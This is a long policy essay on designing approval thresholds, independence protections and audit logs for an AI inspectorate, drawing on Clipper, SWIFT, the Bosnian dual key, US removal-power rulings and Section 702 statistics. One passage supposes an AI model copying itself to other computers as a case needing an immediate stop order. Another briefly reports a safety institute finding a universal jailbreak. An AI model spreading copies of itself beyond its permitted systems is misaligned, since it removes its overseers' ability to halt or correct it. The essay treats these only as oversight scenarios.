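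Many people objected before the system was in use. In its notice adopting the standard, NIST (1994) reported that seven federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals were concerned that the government had proposed the standard without announcing the details. Commenters also complained that they didn't know who the escrow agents would be, and said the system needed a way to enforce the end of a wiretap's authorisation.

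The word "escrow" implied more than that. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that in ordinary escrow, the parties can see all the terms, and the law places formal duties on the agent. NIST told the Senate that a government working group was looking at organisations outside the Cabinet departments as alternative escrow agents.

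Clipper failed before anyone could learn much from it. According to the Crypto Museum, the chip was used in only one product, an AT&T telephone encryptor. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. There is no public record of either agent refusing a request, but so few people bought the phones that they had little to refuse. Independent agents might not have saved the project, because many critics opposed any government access, but the administration made the critics' case easier by giving both halves of the key to agents with the same boss.

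### Checks on European payment data

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to provide messages that might help trace terrorist money. When SWIFT stopped keeping copies of European messages in the United States, the Treasury needed the EU's agreement to continue. That agreement took effect in August 2010 and requires approval at two stages. Europol first checks that each request for bulk data is as narrow as possible. Once the data reaches Washington, overseers check what the Treasury's analysts search for.

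Europol's data protection supervisors inspected the first stage in November 2010 and found four requests that were almost identical and too abstract to verify. American officials had given Europol staff more information orally, but the inspectors could not find out what it was. EDRi's *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards* pointed out that Europol had approved every request anyway. The European Parliament's *SWIFT implementation report* (2011) records one member comparing the arrangement to "putting the fox in charge of the chicken coop". Isabel Cruz, who chaired the supervisory body, told members that a judicial body should have had the job.

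Europol is formally independent of the US government, but it wants the intelligence the programme produces. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which covers the three years to November 2021, found that almost half of the leads from all searches went to Europol. An approver that benefits from approving requests is a poor judge of whether they are too broad, even if nobody gives it orders.

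Its checks did become more thorough. During those three years, the American requests averaged 136 pages, and Europol verified all 33 of them, usually within a day or two. EDPS (2019), the EU's privacy watchdog, inspected this work and concluded that Europol managed it well overall. It also found some odd gaps:

- The Treasury justified its choice of countries and message types with a yearly analysis that Europol had never seen.
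- New requests repeated most of the previous month's text without marking what had changed.
- Nobody checked that Europol and SWIFT had received the same request.

The last gap is serious because Europol could have approved one text while SWIFT acted on another, though there is no evidence that this happened. Europol's approval also does little to limit the amount of data. In their second inspection, quoted in Statewatch's *Transfer of personal financial data by Europol to the United States*, Europol's supervisors noted that Europol did not know how much data SWIFT actually sent. Statewatch's *Report on the Europol's implementation of the TFTP agreement*, which covers a later inspection, still describes a "massive, regular" transfer, which is in tension with the idea of narrow requests.

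The second stage has a better record, and it is one of the rare cases with a public count of what was prevented. SWIFT appoints three full-time overseers, and the European Commission appoints a fourth. They can watch searches as they happen, demand a better reason and block any search. The Treasury does not pass on results until they have finished checking them. Over the three years, the overseers checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114, or about one in 260.

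The overseers blocked those searches because the search terms were too broad, which is very different from detecting a plot to spy on a politician. The joint review team also examined 20 searches and found no breaches, but such a small sample is weak evidence. If 1% of all searches had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have contained no breaches about 82% of the time.

The overseers refused requests much more often than Europol did, probably in part because their decisions were smaller. An overseer judges one search, with a stated reason, and an analyst who is refused may need only a few minutes to narrow the terms. If Europol refused a monthly request, it would interrupt the whole programme, including the leads it wants. The two sides planned another review for early 2024, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

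### The dual key in Bosnia

During the war in Bosnia, the United Nations had lightly armed peacekeepers on the ground and NATO had the aircraft. In August 1993 they agreed that air strikes would need the consent of both the UN force commander and NATO's southern commander, an arrangement that became known as the "dual key". The UN secretary-general would authorise the first use of air power. The UN had good reason to want a veto, because Bosnian Serb forces could take revenge on its troops. In April 1994, Bosnian Serb forces took about 150 UN personnel hostage after NATO attacked them near the town of Goražde.

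*The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a United Nations report by Secretary-General Kofi Annan, describes the delays in detail. Peacekeepers first requested air support on March 12, 1994, when a Serb tank was shelling the area around Bihać. The approvals took so long that no aircraft attacked. NATO's southern commander also held back, refusing to approve more attacks on individual tanks and similar targets after a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft near Goražde that April.

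The worst failure came at Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area. On the morning of July 11, 1995, its Dutch peacekeepers sat in their bunkers waiting for air strikes that they thought had already been arranged, while their superiors waited for them to report a new attack. The Dutch asked for air support at about 7:45, but Sarajevo did not receive a usable request until around 10:00. Accounts differ on whether missing details, the wrong form or a broken fax line caused part of the delay. The UN's senior officials approved the request at 12:17. By then the aircraft, in the air since 6:00, had gone back to Italy to refuel. Two of them dropped bombs at about 14:40, when the town had already fallen. Over the following days, Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys.

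Unlike Clipper's, the two keys were actually independent, and they stopped action that the UN's own mandate clearly allowed. Participants at a 2015 conference of former decision-makers agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). But most of the delay at Srebrenica happened inside the UN, before requests reached NATO. A Dutch request had to pass a headquarters in Tuzla, another in Sarajevo, the force commander, the secretary-general's special representative and then NATO. A 5-of-5 rule like this blocks 41% of proper requests even when each key holder is right nine times out of ten.

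UN leaders were also reluctant to approve air strikes. Annan, who was in charge of peacekeeping at the time, wrote that they feared reprisals, interrupted aid and being drawn into the war. RFE/RL reported that the UN official David Harland saw at least an initial case that the lack of air strikes was a major reason Srebrenica fell. He ultimately blamed the UN force's command structure. A faster procedure would not have helped much if UN leaders still wanted to refuse.

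Two weeks later, the secretary-general delegated the UN's key to the force commander, who no longer needed a civilian's approval. The UN and NATO also began settling in advance which kinds of attack would trigger a response. On August 28 a mortar attack on Sarajevo killed 38 civilians. Both keys were still required, and both commanders turned theirs the next day, according to *Operation Deliberate Force*, a history of the bombing campaign that followed. Governments had become much more willing to use force by then, so the new procedure doesn't fully explain the quick approval.

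### Approvals for the example inspectorate

The inspectorate should require more approvals for actions that are harder to reverse, so sharing a document should need more approvals than stopping a training run. Routine work should not need a committee. If an inspector needed three signatures to see which companies are training models this month, the signatories would soon approve every request without reading it.

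| Act | Normal approval | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a summary entry in the register | One inspector, who records a reason | The same |
| Opening a sealed incident report or test file | 2 of 3 holders outside the inspectorate | The same, from deputies on call |
| Stopping a training run | The inspectorate and a judge | The inspectorate alone, for up to 48 hours |
| Sending findings to another agency | 4 of 5 holders chosen by different bodies | An inspector may warn the police of a threat to life, giving only the facts they need |

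The five holders for the last act could come from the inspectorate, the courts, the data protection authority, the national audit office and a parliamentary committee. How they get their seats matters as much as how many there are. With n holders and a threshold of k, anyone who controls k seats can approve anything, and anyone who controls n − k + 1 can block everything. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two seats are enough to block, so no person or body should appoint more than one holder.

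Developers should be told about a planned disclosure and have a chance to object, unless a warning would ruin an investigation. They should not hold a key, because a company with a veto could block the release of any finding about itself, and a rival with a vote might be too eager to release it. Police should not hold a key when they are requesting the data, for the same reason Europol was an awkward choice.

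Both holders need to approve the same request. The inspectorate could send each of them the full text with changes marked, along with its fingerprint, and the holders could compare fingerprints before signing. That would close the gap between Europol and SWIFT with little effort, but it wouldn't reveal a false reason for a request. In Mainz, officials reportedly got past the Luca app's two-party lock by inventing an infection, so at least one holder needs the right to see the underlying evidence or to phone somebody who has seen it.

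The inspectorate should also encrypt each sealed record with a separate key. If one key opened all of them, the holders who agreed to release a single incident report would unlock the entire archive.

Most planning for emergencies needs to happen beforehand. The law should define an emergency, name a deputy for every holder and provide a single way to submit a request, so that people don't lose time using the wrong form. It should also say what happens when someone doesn't answer. If the judge hasn't answered after 48 hours, the stop should end and the run may continue. If the holders haven't answered a request to share findings, the findings should not be shared.

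Under the 48-hour rule, a director acting in bad faith could halt a competitor's run for two days before a major release, and a judge who lifts the order afterwards can't restore the lost time. Requiring a second signature from an on-call deputy outside the inspectorate would prevent some of this abuse, but the deputy might not answer the phone. I would accept that risk for most stops, but not for a model already copying itself to other computers, where an hour's delay could make the order useless.

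## Independent boards and officials

A 4-of-5 rule protects a sealed record only while the five key holders can safely refuse to open it. A minister who can dismiss them can pressure them to use their keys. Lawmakers try to prevent this by making officials and boards independent, but independence has several parts, and a body can have some without the rest. The best known is removal protection, which lets a government dismiss an official only for stated causes such as neglect or misconduct.

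| Part | What it mainly blocks | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment shared between several bodies | One leader choosing allies who will reinterpret the body's powers | Leave seats empty |
| Fixed and staggered terms | Replacing everyone after an election | Abolish the body and create a new one |
| Removal protection | Punishing an official who refuses an improper request | Find or invent a cause |
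| A protected budget | Hollowing out, and threats before each funding decision | Add new duties without new money |
| A legal right to information | Hiding a new use of data from the people who should notice it | Share access by phone, leaving no record to ask for |
| Power to publish without clearance | Softened findings and unannounced changes | Classify the material |
| Power to bind | Ignoring the body's conclusions | Act under a different law |

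None of these safeguards does much to prevent mission creep. A director with secure tenure and ample funding can expand the institution's role in good faith, and protection from removal then makes the change harder to correct. The commission that reviews INTERPOL's files can order deletions, while many watchdogs can only give advice, which officials can ignore. But the power to give binding orders also makes a board more worth taking over.

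### How long a takeover takes

Staggered terms delay a new government's control of a board by a predictable amount. If n members serve terms of T years that end at even intervals, a seat opens every T/n years. A president who starts with no allies on the board needs to fill m = (n + 1)/2 seats for a majority, which takes between (m − 1) × T/n and m × T/n years, depending on how soon the first seat opens.

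| US body | Members | Term | Time to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | 5 | 6 years | 2.4 to 3.6 years |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years | 2.8 to 4.2 years |
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 6 to 8 years |

Real takeovers are usually faster, because members resign early and a president inherits some allies. But the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is clearly designed to outlast a four-year presidency. All these numbers assume the president has to wait for terms to end. If he can dismiss members at will, the time to a majority depends mostly on how fast the Senate confirms their successors, and he can stop a board from working long before he has a majority.

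### The privacy board loses its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether American counterterrorism programmes respect people's privacy. Congress created it in 2004 as part of the White House, then rebuilt it in 2007 as a separate agency. The 2007 law dropped a sentence saying that members served at the president's "pleasure".

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two of the board's Democrats, telling them to resign within two days or be fired. Both refused and were fired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump had nominated both men in 2018. He also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, which left one part-time Republican member, Beth Williams, on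 a board that needs three members to conduct business.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, but Franklin did not, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). On May 21, 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Congress had implicitly protected the members from removal, and he ordered the board to treat them as never removed.

The appeals court suspended that order on July 1 at the government's request. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges said that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power to remove officials, and that the board's law contained no such language. Courts have occasionally inferred such a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, and the privacy board just analyses what agencies do and gives advice.

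The dismissed members told the appeals court that the law's history made Congress's intent clear enough, since Congress had deleted the "pleasure" sentence and given members fixed, staggered terms (MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025)). The Justice Department found it implausible that Congress would rewrite so much of the law but leave a removal limit unstated (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)). That argument is hard to answer, because Congress could have made its intent explicit with one sentence in the 2007 act.

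In October 2025 the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Supreme Court decided that case in June 2026. In mid-November the privacy board's case still appeared to be undecided, and James was urging the judges to side with the dismissed members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

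Because of the delay, the members have already lost much of what they could win. Under Walton's order, Felten could serve no later than January 29, 2026, and that date passed while the case was on hold. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If he alone rejoined Williams, the board would have two members, still one short of a quorum. The government has kept the board from working for almost two years without a final ruling that the dismissals were legal.

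### What staff could publish without a board

Soon after the dismissals, LeBlanc predicted that the board would be unable to report on Section 702 before Congress had to renew it in 2026. That law lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. He also listed unfinished projects on facial recognition at airports, the FBI's use of openly available information, and teams that question travellers at the border (Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* (2025)).

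On April 2, 2026, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*. They could do this because of two votes the full board took before dismissals left it without a quorum. In October 2024 it adopted a policy on how the agency would operate without a quorum, and in December it approved the project. The staff obtained new data from the intelligence agencies, sent a classified version of the report to Congress, and criticised some of the FBI's technology.

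But no quorum of the board voted on the 2026 report, according to its first footnote. The board had split three to two in its 2023 report on the same programme. The majority asked for court approval of searches for Americans' communications, Williams was among the dissenters, and readers in Congress could compare both positions. The 2026 report has only one set of conclusions, which seem closer to Williams's side, and no member from the other side remained to answer them.

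Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said no one should "fall for it". A spokesperson replied that the board was producing professional staff reports under rules that a full board had adopted, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Both have a point, because the staff's numbers may be entirely accurate, but a reader can't tell which awkward questions a divided board would have asked.

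Williams has pointed out that the board also lacked a quorum in 2017–18 and 2021–22 (Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*). But those gaps did not show future members that they could lose their jobs for disagreeing with the president. LeBlanc was particularly worried about this effect, and said that European officials who had relied on the board's reports when approving data transfers to the United States would notice it too.

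### Two rulings on one day

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* how far Congress can protect such officials from removal. The law allowed the president to remove FTC members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya in 2025 without alleging any of these. Their dismissal letters said that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

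Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that upheld the same protection after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed an FTC commissioner. The Court overruled it six to three. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president and makes him responsible for seeing that officials carry out the laws faithfully. Because the FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, imposes penalties and sues on behalf of the United States, Roberts concluded that its members use the president's power and that the president must be able to remove them.

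This rests on an argument about democracy, that voters can't dismiss an FTC commissioner but can vote out a president who keeps a bad one. The D.C. Circuit had made the same point about the privacy board, writing that wrongly protecting appointees from removal cuts the link between the people and their elected president. The argument applies with some force to AI, because if a protected director halted every large training run in the country for a year, voters would have no obvious person to punish.

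The argument is weaker for actions voters can't see. A president who quietly asked for a competitor's entry in a register of training runs would face no electoral penalty, because few people would find out. Elections are also a poor check on any single decision, since each voter has one vote to express a view on wars, prices and everything else. So presidential control seems easier to defend for public orders than for access to secret records.

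Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had ignored precedent and taken it upon itself to settle one of the oldest debates in American history. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, worried that the president now controls agencies that also make rules and judge cases, and wanted those powers returned to Congress and the courts (Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). His concern would favour having a judge, rather than the director of an AI inspectorate, decide whether a training run must stop.

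In *Trump v. Cook*, by contrast, the Court refused, by five votes to four, to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over an allegation, which she denied, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking the job. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

Roberts wrote that the Federal Reserve belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power, and stressed the country's tradition of keeping central banking away from politics. Federal law allows the president to remove governors "for cause", which the majority read as requiring notice and a chance to respond. Judges should also ask whether the alleged cause shows that a governor is unfit, or whether the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. The Court left open whether the mortgage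 allegation was serious enough, so Trump can try again with a proper procedure.

Cook's case also shows that removal protection gives a president a reason to search an official's past for grounds to fire them. The official then has to answer the accusation in public, perhaps at great expense. This is still much better for a watchdog than being fired by a two-line email, because the process takes time and other people can see it.

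A new AI regulator probably wouldn't qualify for the Federal Reserve's exception to the president's power to dismiss officials. It would have no long history of independence, and if it inspected and fined companies, it would closely resemble the FTC, whose members the president can now dismiss for any reason. The FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI this year.

### Protections that survived

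The Court said in *Slaughter* that an agency exercising no part of the executive power may still fall outside the rule. A board that only reads records and publishes advice plausibly fits that description, although the Court declined to define the boundary. American law may therefore allow a watchdog's members to have protection from removal or the power to give orders, but not both. The privacy board's members cannot issue binding orders, but they may still lack protection because the board's statute never mentions removal.

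Congress can also require someone else's consent to a dismissal. It gave a separate advisory board the final say over hiring and firing the heads of government-funded broadcasters, to protect their journalism. Leaders of the US Agency for Global Media tried to fire Michael Abramowitz, the director of Voice of America, without asking that board. In *Abramowitz v. Lake* (Pillard, 2026), decided on November 10, the D.C. Circuit held the consent rule constitutional and upheld an order against firing him without the board's approval.

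Trump had removed most of the advisory board's members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. Unlike the empty seats at the privacy board, which had stopped the watchdog's work, these stopped the dismissal, because nobody could approve it. A president could still appoint a friendlier advisory board, but getting its members confirmed by the Senate takes time. The ruling also concerns an official several levels below the president, so it wouldn't necessarily protect the head of an inspectorate.

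Less senior officials may also lack protection from removal. Immigration judges are challenging a finding that the president can remove them at will, and the full Federal Circuit, another appeals court, has agreed to hear the case (Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*). If the judges lose, a future AI inspector who refuses to hand over a file could also be removable at will.

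### A term cut short in Hungary

European law protects some regulators much more strongly, but its courts can also be too slow to keep an official in office. András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008. The government replaced his office with a new authority, ended his term on December 31, 2011, and appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead the authority for nine years.

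The European Commission sued, and in April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Hungary* that Hungary had broken EU law, which requires data protection supervisors to act with complete independence. A government may reorganise such an office, but it has to respect the current supervisor's term. Otherwise the threat of early removal could make a supervisor obey politicians without being ordered to. Hungary could have let Jóri run the new authority until his term ended.

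Hungary had argued that the only way to remedy the breach was to remove Péterfalvi early and reinstate Jóri, and that this would repeat the same offence against a different person. The court didn't accept this as a reason to drop the case, but it didn't reinstate Jóri either. By then he had less than six months of his original term left. Hungary reportedly apologised and paid him compensation, and Péterfalvi stayed in office.

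The ruling restored the legal principle and gave other governments a reason to hesitate before doing the same, but it came too late for Jóri to make the decisions he would have made in 2012 and 2013. EU law has since become more specific. Under the GDPR, members of data protection authorities serve for at least four years, and governments can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Each authority also has its own staff and a separate public budget. If governments expect courts to enforce these rules, the rules can prevent a dismissal, which is better than having a court rule it unlawful years later.

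### The American AI testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre has almost none of these protections. Congress passed no law setting its purpose or protecting its director. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI.

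The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. If an experienced tester costs $400,000 a year including equipment, the centre's budget covers 25 testers and nothing else. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. After his replacement resigned, the head of the parent institute took over as acting director on top of his main job.

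In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that staff reported informally to the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Together, these changes have weakened the centre considerably, and none of them required anyone to break a law. The centre's silence also makes it harder to check whether officials are softening findings for the industry. If it routinely published every completed test, or had to, outsiders could at least compare its findings before and after the new arrangement.

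Some people welcome the White House connection because being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre also relies on voluntary cooperation, so it needs a powerful backer, and developers are more likely to cooperate with somebody who speaks for the president. This is a serious argument for an agency whose independence has so far come with a tiny budget and no permanent leader. But the centre would lose this influence if Trump lost interest, and he could ask for favours in return for his support. A bigger budget would be good evidence for the optimists only if the centre also began publishing results regularly.

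Britain's AI Security Institute shows that legal independence isn't the only thing that matters. It began in November 2023 with "safety" in its name, and ministers renamed it in February 2025. It belongs to a government department, and a minister could redirect it. Yet Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a "universal jailbreak" (a method for getting past the model's safeguards on many kinds of request), and published the result. Money, skilled staff and a habit of publishing have worked there so far. But the institute hasn't yet faced a government that badly wanted a result hidden, so we can't tell from its record whether the habit would hold.

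### Designing an AI regulator after Slaughter

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, proposes a five-member commission of that name. It could investigate companies, demand regular reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein prefers an independent body in principle, to reduce political pressure, but thinks Congress probably can't create one now. As a substitute, the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause.

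Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce this promise. It might still make a dismissal more politically damaging, since journalists could quote a clear statement. But presidents break promises when the stakes are high enough, which is when this one would matter most, and a new president might not feel bound by it. Sunstein also suggests making AI companies fund the commission. That could protect its budget from a hostile Congress, but the law would have to set a fixed funding formula, or the companies could use the money as leverage.

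Other proposals accept political control. Senate Majority Leader John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release. The Treasury wants a version of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, that would report to a Treasury official. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects that both would ultimately answer to a federal official whom the president can fire at will. He overstates slightly when he says that every agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, because the Supreme Court left room for bodies without executive power to remain independent. But an office that can block a release clearly has executive power.

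Gadinis prefers the model of international accounting standards. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write these standards, and for about 25 years it worked like a club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the committee became a board separate from the industry that funded it. Board members gave up their jobs at firms, worked full-time and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

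A similar board for AI would set requirements for frontier developers, and auditors would check that developers met them. A private body that only writes standards is harder to repurpose because it has no register to hand over and no power to issue stop orders, and a president can't fire its members. Several countries could also adopt the same standards without trusting one another's regulators.

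The international accounting board's design did not fully protect it from political pressure, however. In October 2008, as banks were failing, European politicians pressed the board to relax a rule on how banks valued their assets, and it did so within days, without its usual public consultation. Powerful governments can sway a private board by threatening to stop using its rules, even if none of them can dismiss its members.

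Good standards also depend on the people who check compliance. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors, but the SEC appoints and can remove that board's members, and the president can presumably now dismiss SEC commissioners. AI auditors would need similar supervision, which would again involve the official whom Gadinis hoped to avoid. His model is probably best for writing the rules. It is less useful for enforcement, and a private board couldn't order a developer to stop a dangerous run unless a government gave it the power.

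### Boards that companies build

Companies can also create their own overseers, which a president can't dismiss but the company may be able to ignore. Meta's Oversight Board, one of the most developed examples, began hearing appeals in 2020 about posts that Facebook and Instagram had removed or left up. Meta put $130 million into a separate trust to fund it, so managers can't cut the board's salaries after an unwelcome ruling. The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless following them would break the law, but its advice on general policy isn't binding.

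In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. In 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, changes the board said the company had made "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The board had real authority over single posts, but Meta kept the larger decisions for itself. An AI company could similarly let an outside board judge individual safety tests while managers decide which models to test.

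OpenAI's board had much greater formal power. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors could remove the chief executive without asking investors. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

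Gadinis says that the board "dissolved on contact" with the chief executive it was meant to check. The directors contributed to this by explaining so little in public that employees had no good reason to support them. A formal power to dismiss someone is also weaker if that person can take the staff, money and computers with them. The episode shows how little the directors' legal authority counted once everybody else had chosen a side, though it doesn't settle whether they were right about Altman.

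Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is set up differently. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company hold special shares that let them elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors, so managers can't simply appoint friends. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, and the trust acts only through the directors it elects. It isn't known to have overruled the company's managers on a safety decision, so it's unclear how it would perform in a crisis like OpenAI's.

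### Separating access from orders

An American version of the example inspectorate could divide the work between two bodies. The inspectorate would issue stop orders under a director whom the president could dismiss, so voters would at least know whom to blame for them. A narrow law would limit those orders, and a judge would have to approve them. A separate review board would have no power over companies, but it could read the register, the search logs and every request from another agency, and publish its findings.

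Congress could place that board in the legislative branch, beside the Government Accountability Office. The president can't remove the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions, so a board there could investigate and report but couldn't approve or refuse a disclosure.

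If Congress preferred a board in the executive branch, the law creating it should include terms missing from the privacy board's law: "The president may remove a member only for neglect of duty or serious misconduct, after giving written reasons and 30 days to respond. Reorganising the board does not end any member's term. The board may publish an unclassified report without anyone's approval, and each member may publish a dissent."

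Quorum rules are harder to write. Counting only filled seats would prevent dismissals from paralysing the board, but it would also have let Williams issue reports in the whole privacy board's name after the president removed everyone who disagreed with her. It would be safer to confirm a substitute for each member in advance, chosen by the party or institution that chose the member, who would take over the seat automatically. The president might dismiss the substitutes too, but each dismissal would have to be a separate public act, with written reasons that a court could read.

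## Published counts, audit logs and laws that expire

A watchdog can't object to a search it doesn't know about, even if its members' positions are secure. Legislators therefore require agencies to record what they do and publish totals. Sometimes they also set a date for a power to expire, which gives legislators a reason to read those totals before renewing it.

### From a search to a vote

Publishing figures on how a power is used limits that power only if people check the underlying records and act on the results. When an inspector looks up a company in the register, the software logs who searched, for what and why. An auditor compares the log with the rules, and the inspectorate publishes how many searches its staff made and how many were improper. A legislator or judge who sees signs of misuse in the figures then restricts the power.

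If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that an improper search reaches somebody who can act is a product:

chance = P(logged) × P(audited) × P(published) × P(read by someone who can act)

If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is about 66%. Without a log, that chance is zero, even with perfect auditors, full publication and an attentive parliament.

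Auditors can deter misuse without reading the whole log. If an official makes 20 improper searches and the auditor checks a random 5% of the log, there is a 64% chance that the auditor examines at least one of them. It is harder to recognise that the search was improper, as with the licence-plate searches that officers logged only as "investigation".

The log also needs protection from the people it describes. A common method is to store in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. If a director deletes entry 500, the fingerprint in entry 501 no longer matches, and the director has to rebuild every later entry to hide the change. If an outside auditor receives the newest fingerprint every evening, the rebuilt log won't match the auditor's copy. But this method can't reveal a search that the software never recorded, because all the fingerprints still match.

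### How the FBI comes to search for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and it has produced an unusually detailed public record. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the subjects they want intelligence on. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews these certifications and the agencies' procedures, but it doesn't approve individual targets. Analysts pick foreigners abroad and give their email addresses or phone numbers to American companies, which must hand over the messages. The director's office reported about 350,000 targets in 2025, up from about 269,000 in 2023, in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

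The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but they collect any messages an American sends to a target. An FBI agent can later search the stored messages for the American's name, phone number or email address. Officials call this a "U.S. person query", while critics call it a backdoor search because the agent can read an American's messages without a warrant. The agent may be looking for a suspect, or for a victim such as a company that foreign hackers are attacking. The FBI receives messages only for targets relevant to its full national security investigations, which were about 3% of all targets in 2025.

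The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a critical briefing from a legal institute, reports that agents have also searched for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its rules in response, and in April 2024 Congress wrote most of them into law. Agents must now opt in to searching Section 702 data, which the system used to include by default. Before searching for an American, they must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also bans searches made only to find evidence of a crime, except to prevent serious harm or to meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence in court cases.

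### Five yearly counts

The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* gives the FBI's counts back to 2021.

| Twelve months to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The periods run from December to November because the FBI tracks these searches on a schedule set by the surveillance court, but *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, labels them as calendar years. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* reports a rise from 5,518 "in December 2024" to 7,413 "in November 2025", which reads like two monthly totals.

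The FBI counts unique search terms, so the figures don't exactly measure the number of searches or of Americans searched for. A hundred searches for one email address count once, while one person with a name, a passport number and two email addresses can count four times. Agents can also run terms in batches, and if one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. The total officials first published for 2021, 3,394,053, included duplicates. About 1.9 million of that year's terms came from batches agents ran to find possible victims of foreign hackers, so much of the first drop in the figures reflects the end of an unusual operation.

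Officials and reporters can describe the same series very differently by choosing different starting years. The fact sheet's 94% drop is measured from 2022. MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026) reports that the privacy board's staff found a drop of about 87%, which matches a start in 2023. News reports in March 2026 compared the last two years and found a rise of about 35%, which ODNI describes as a slight increase.

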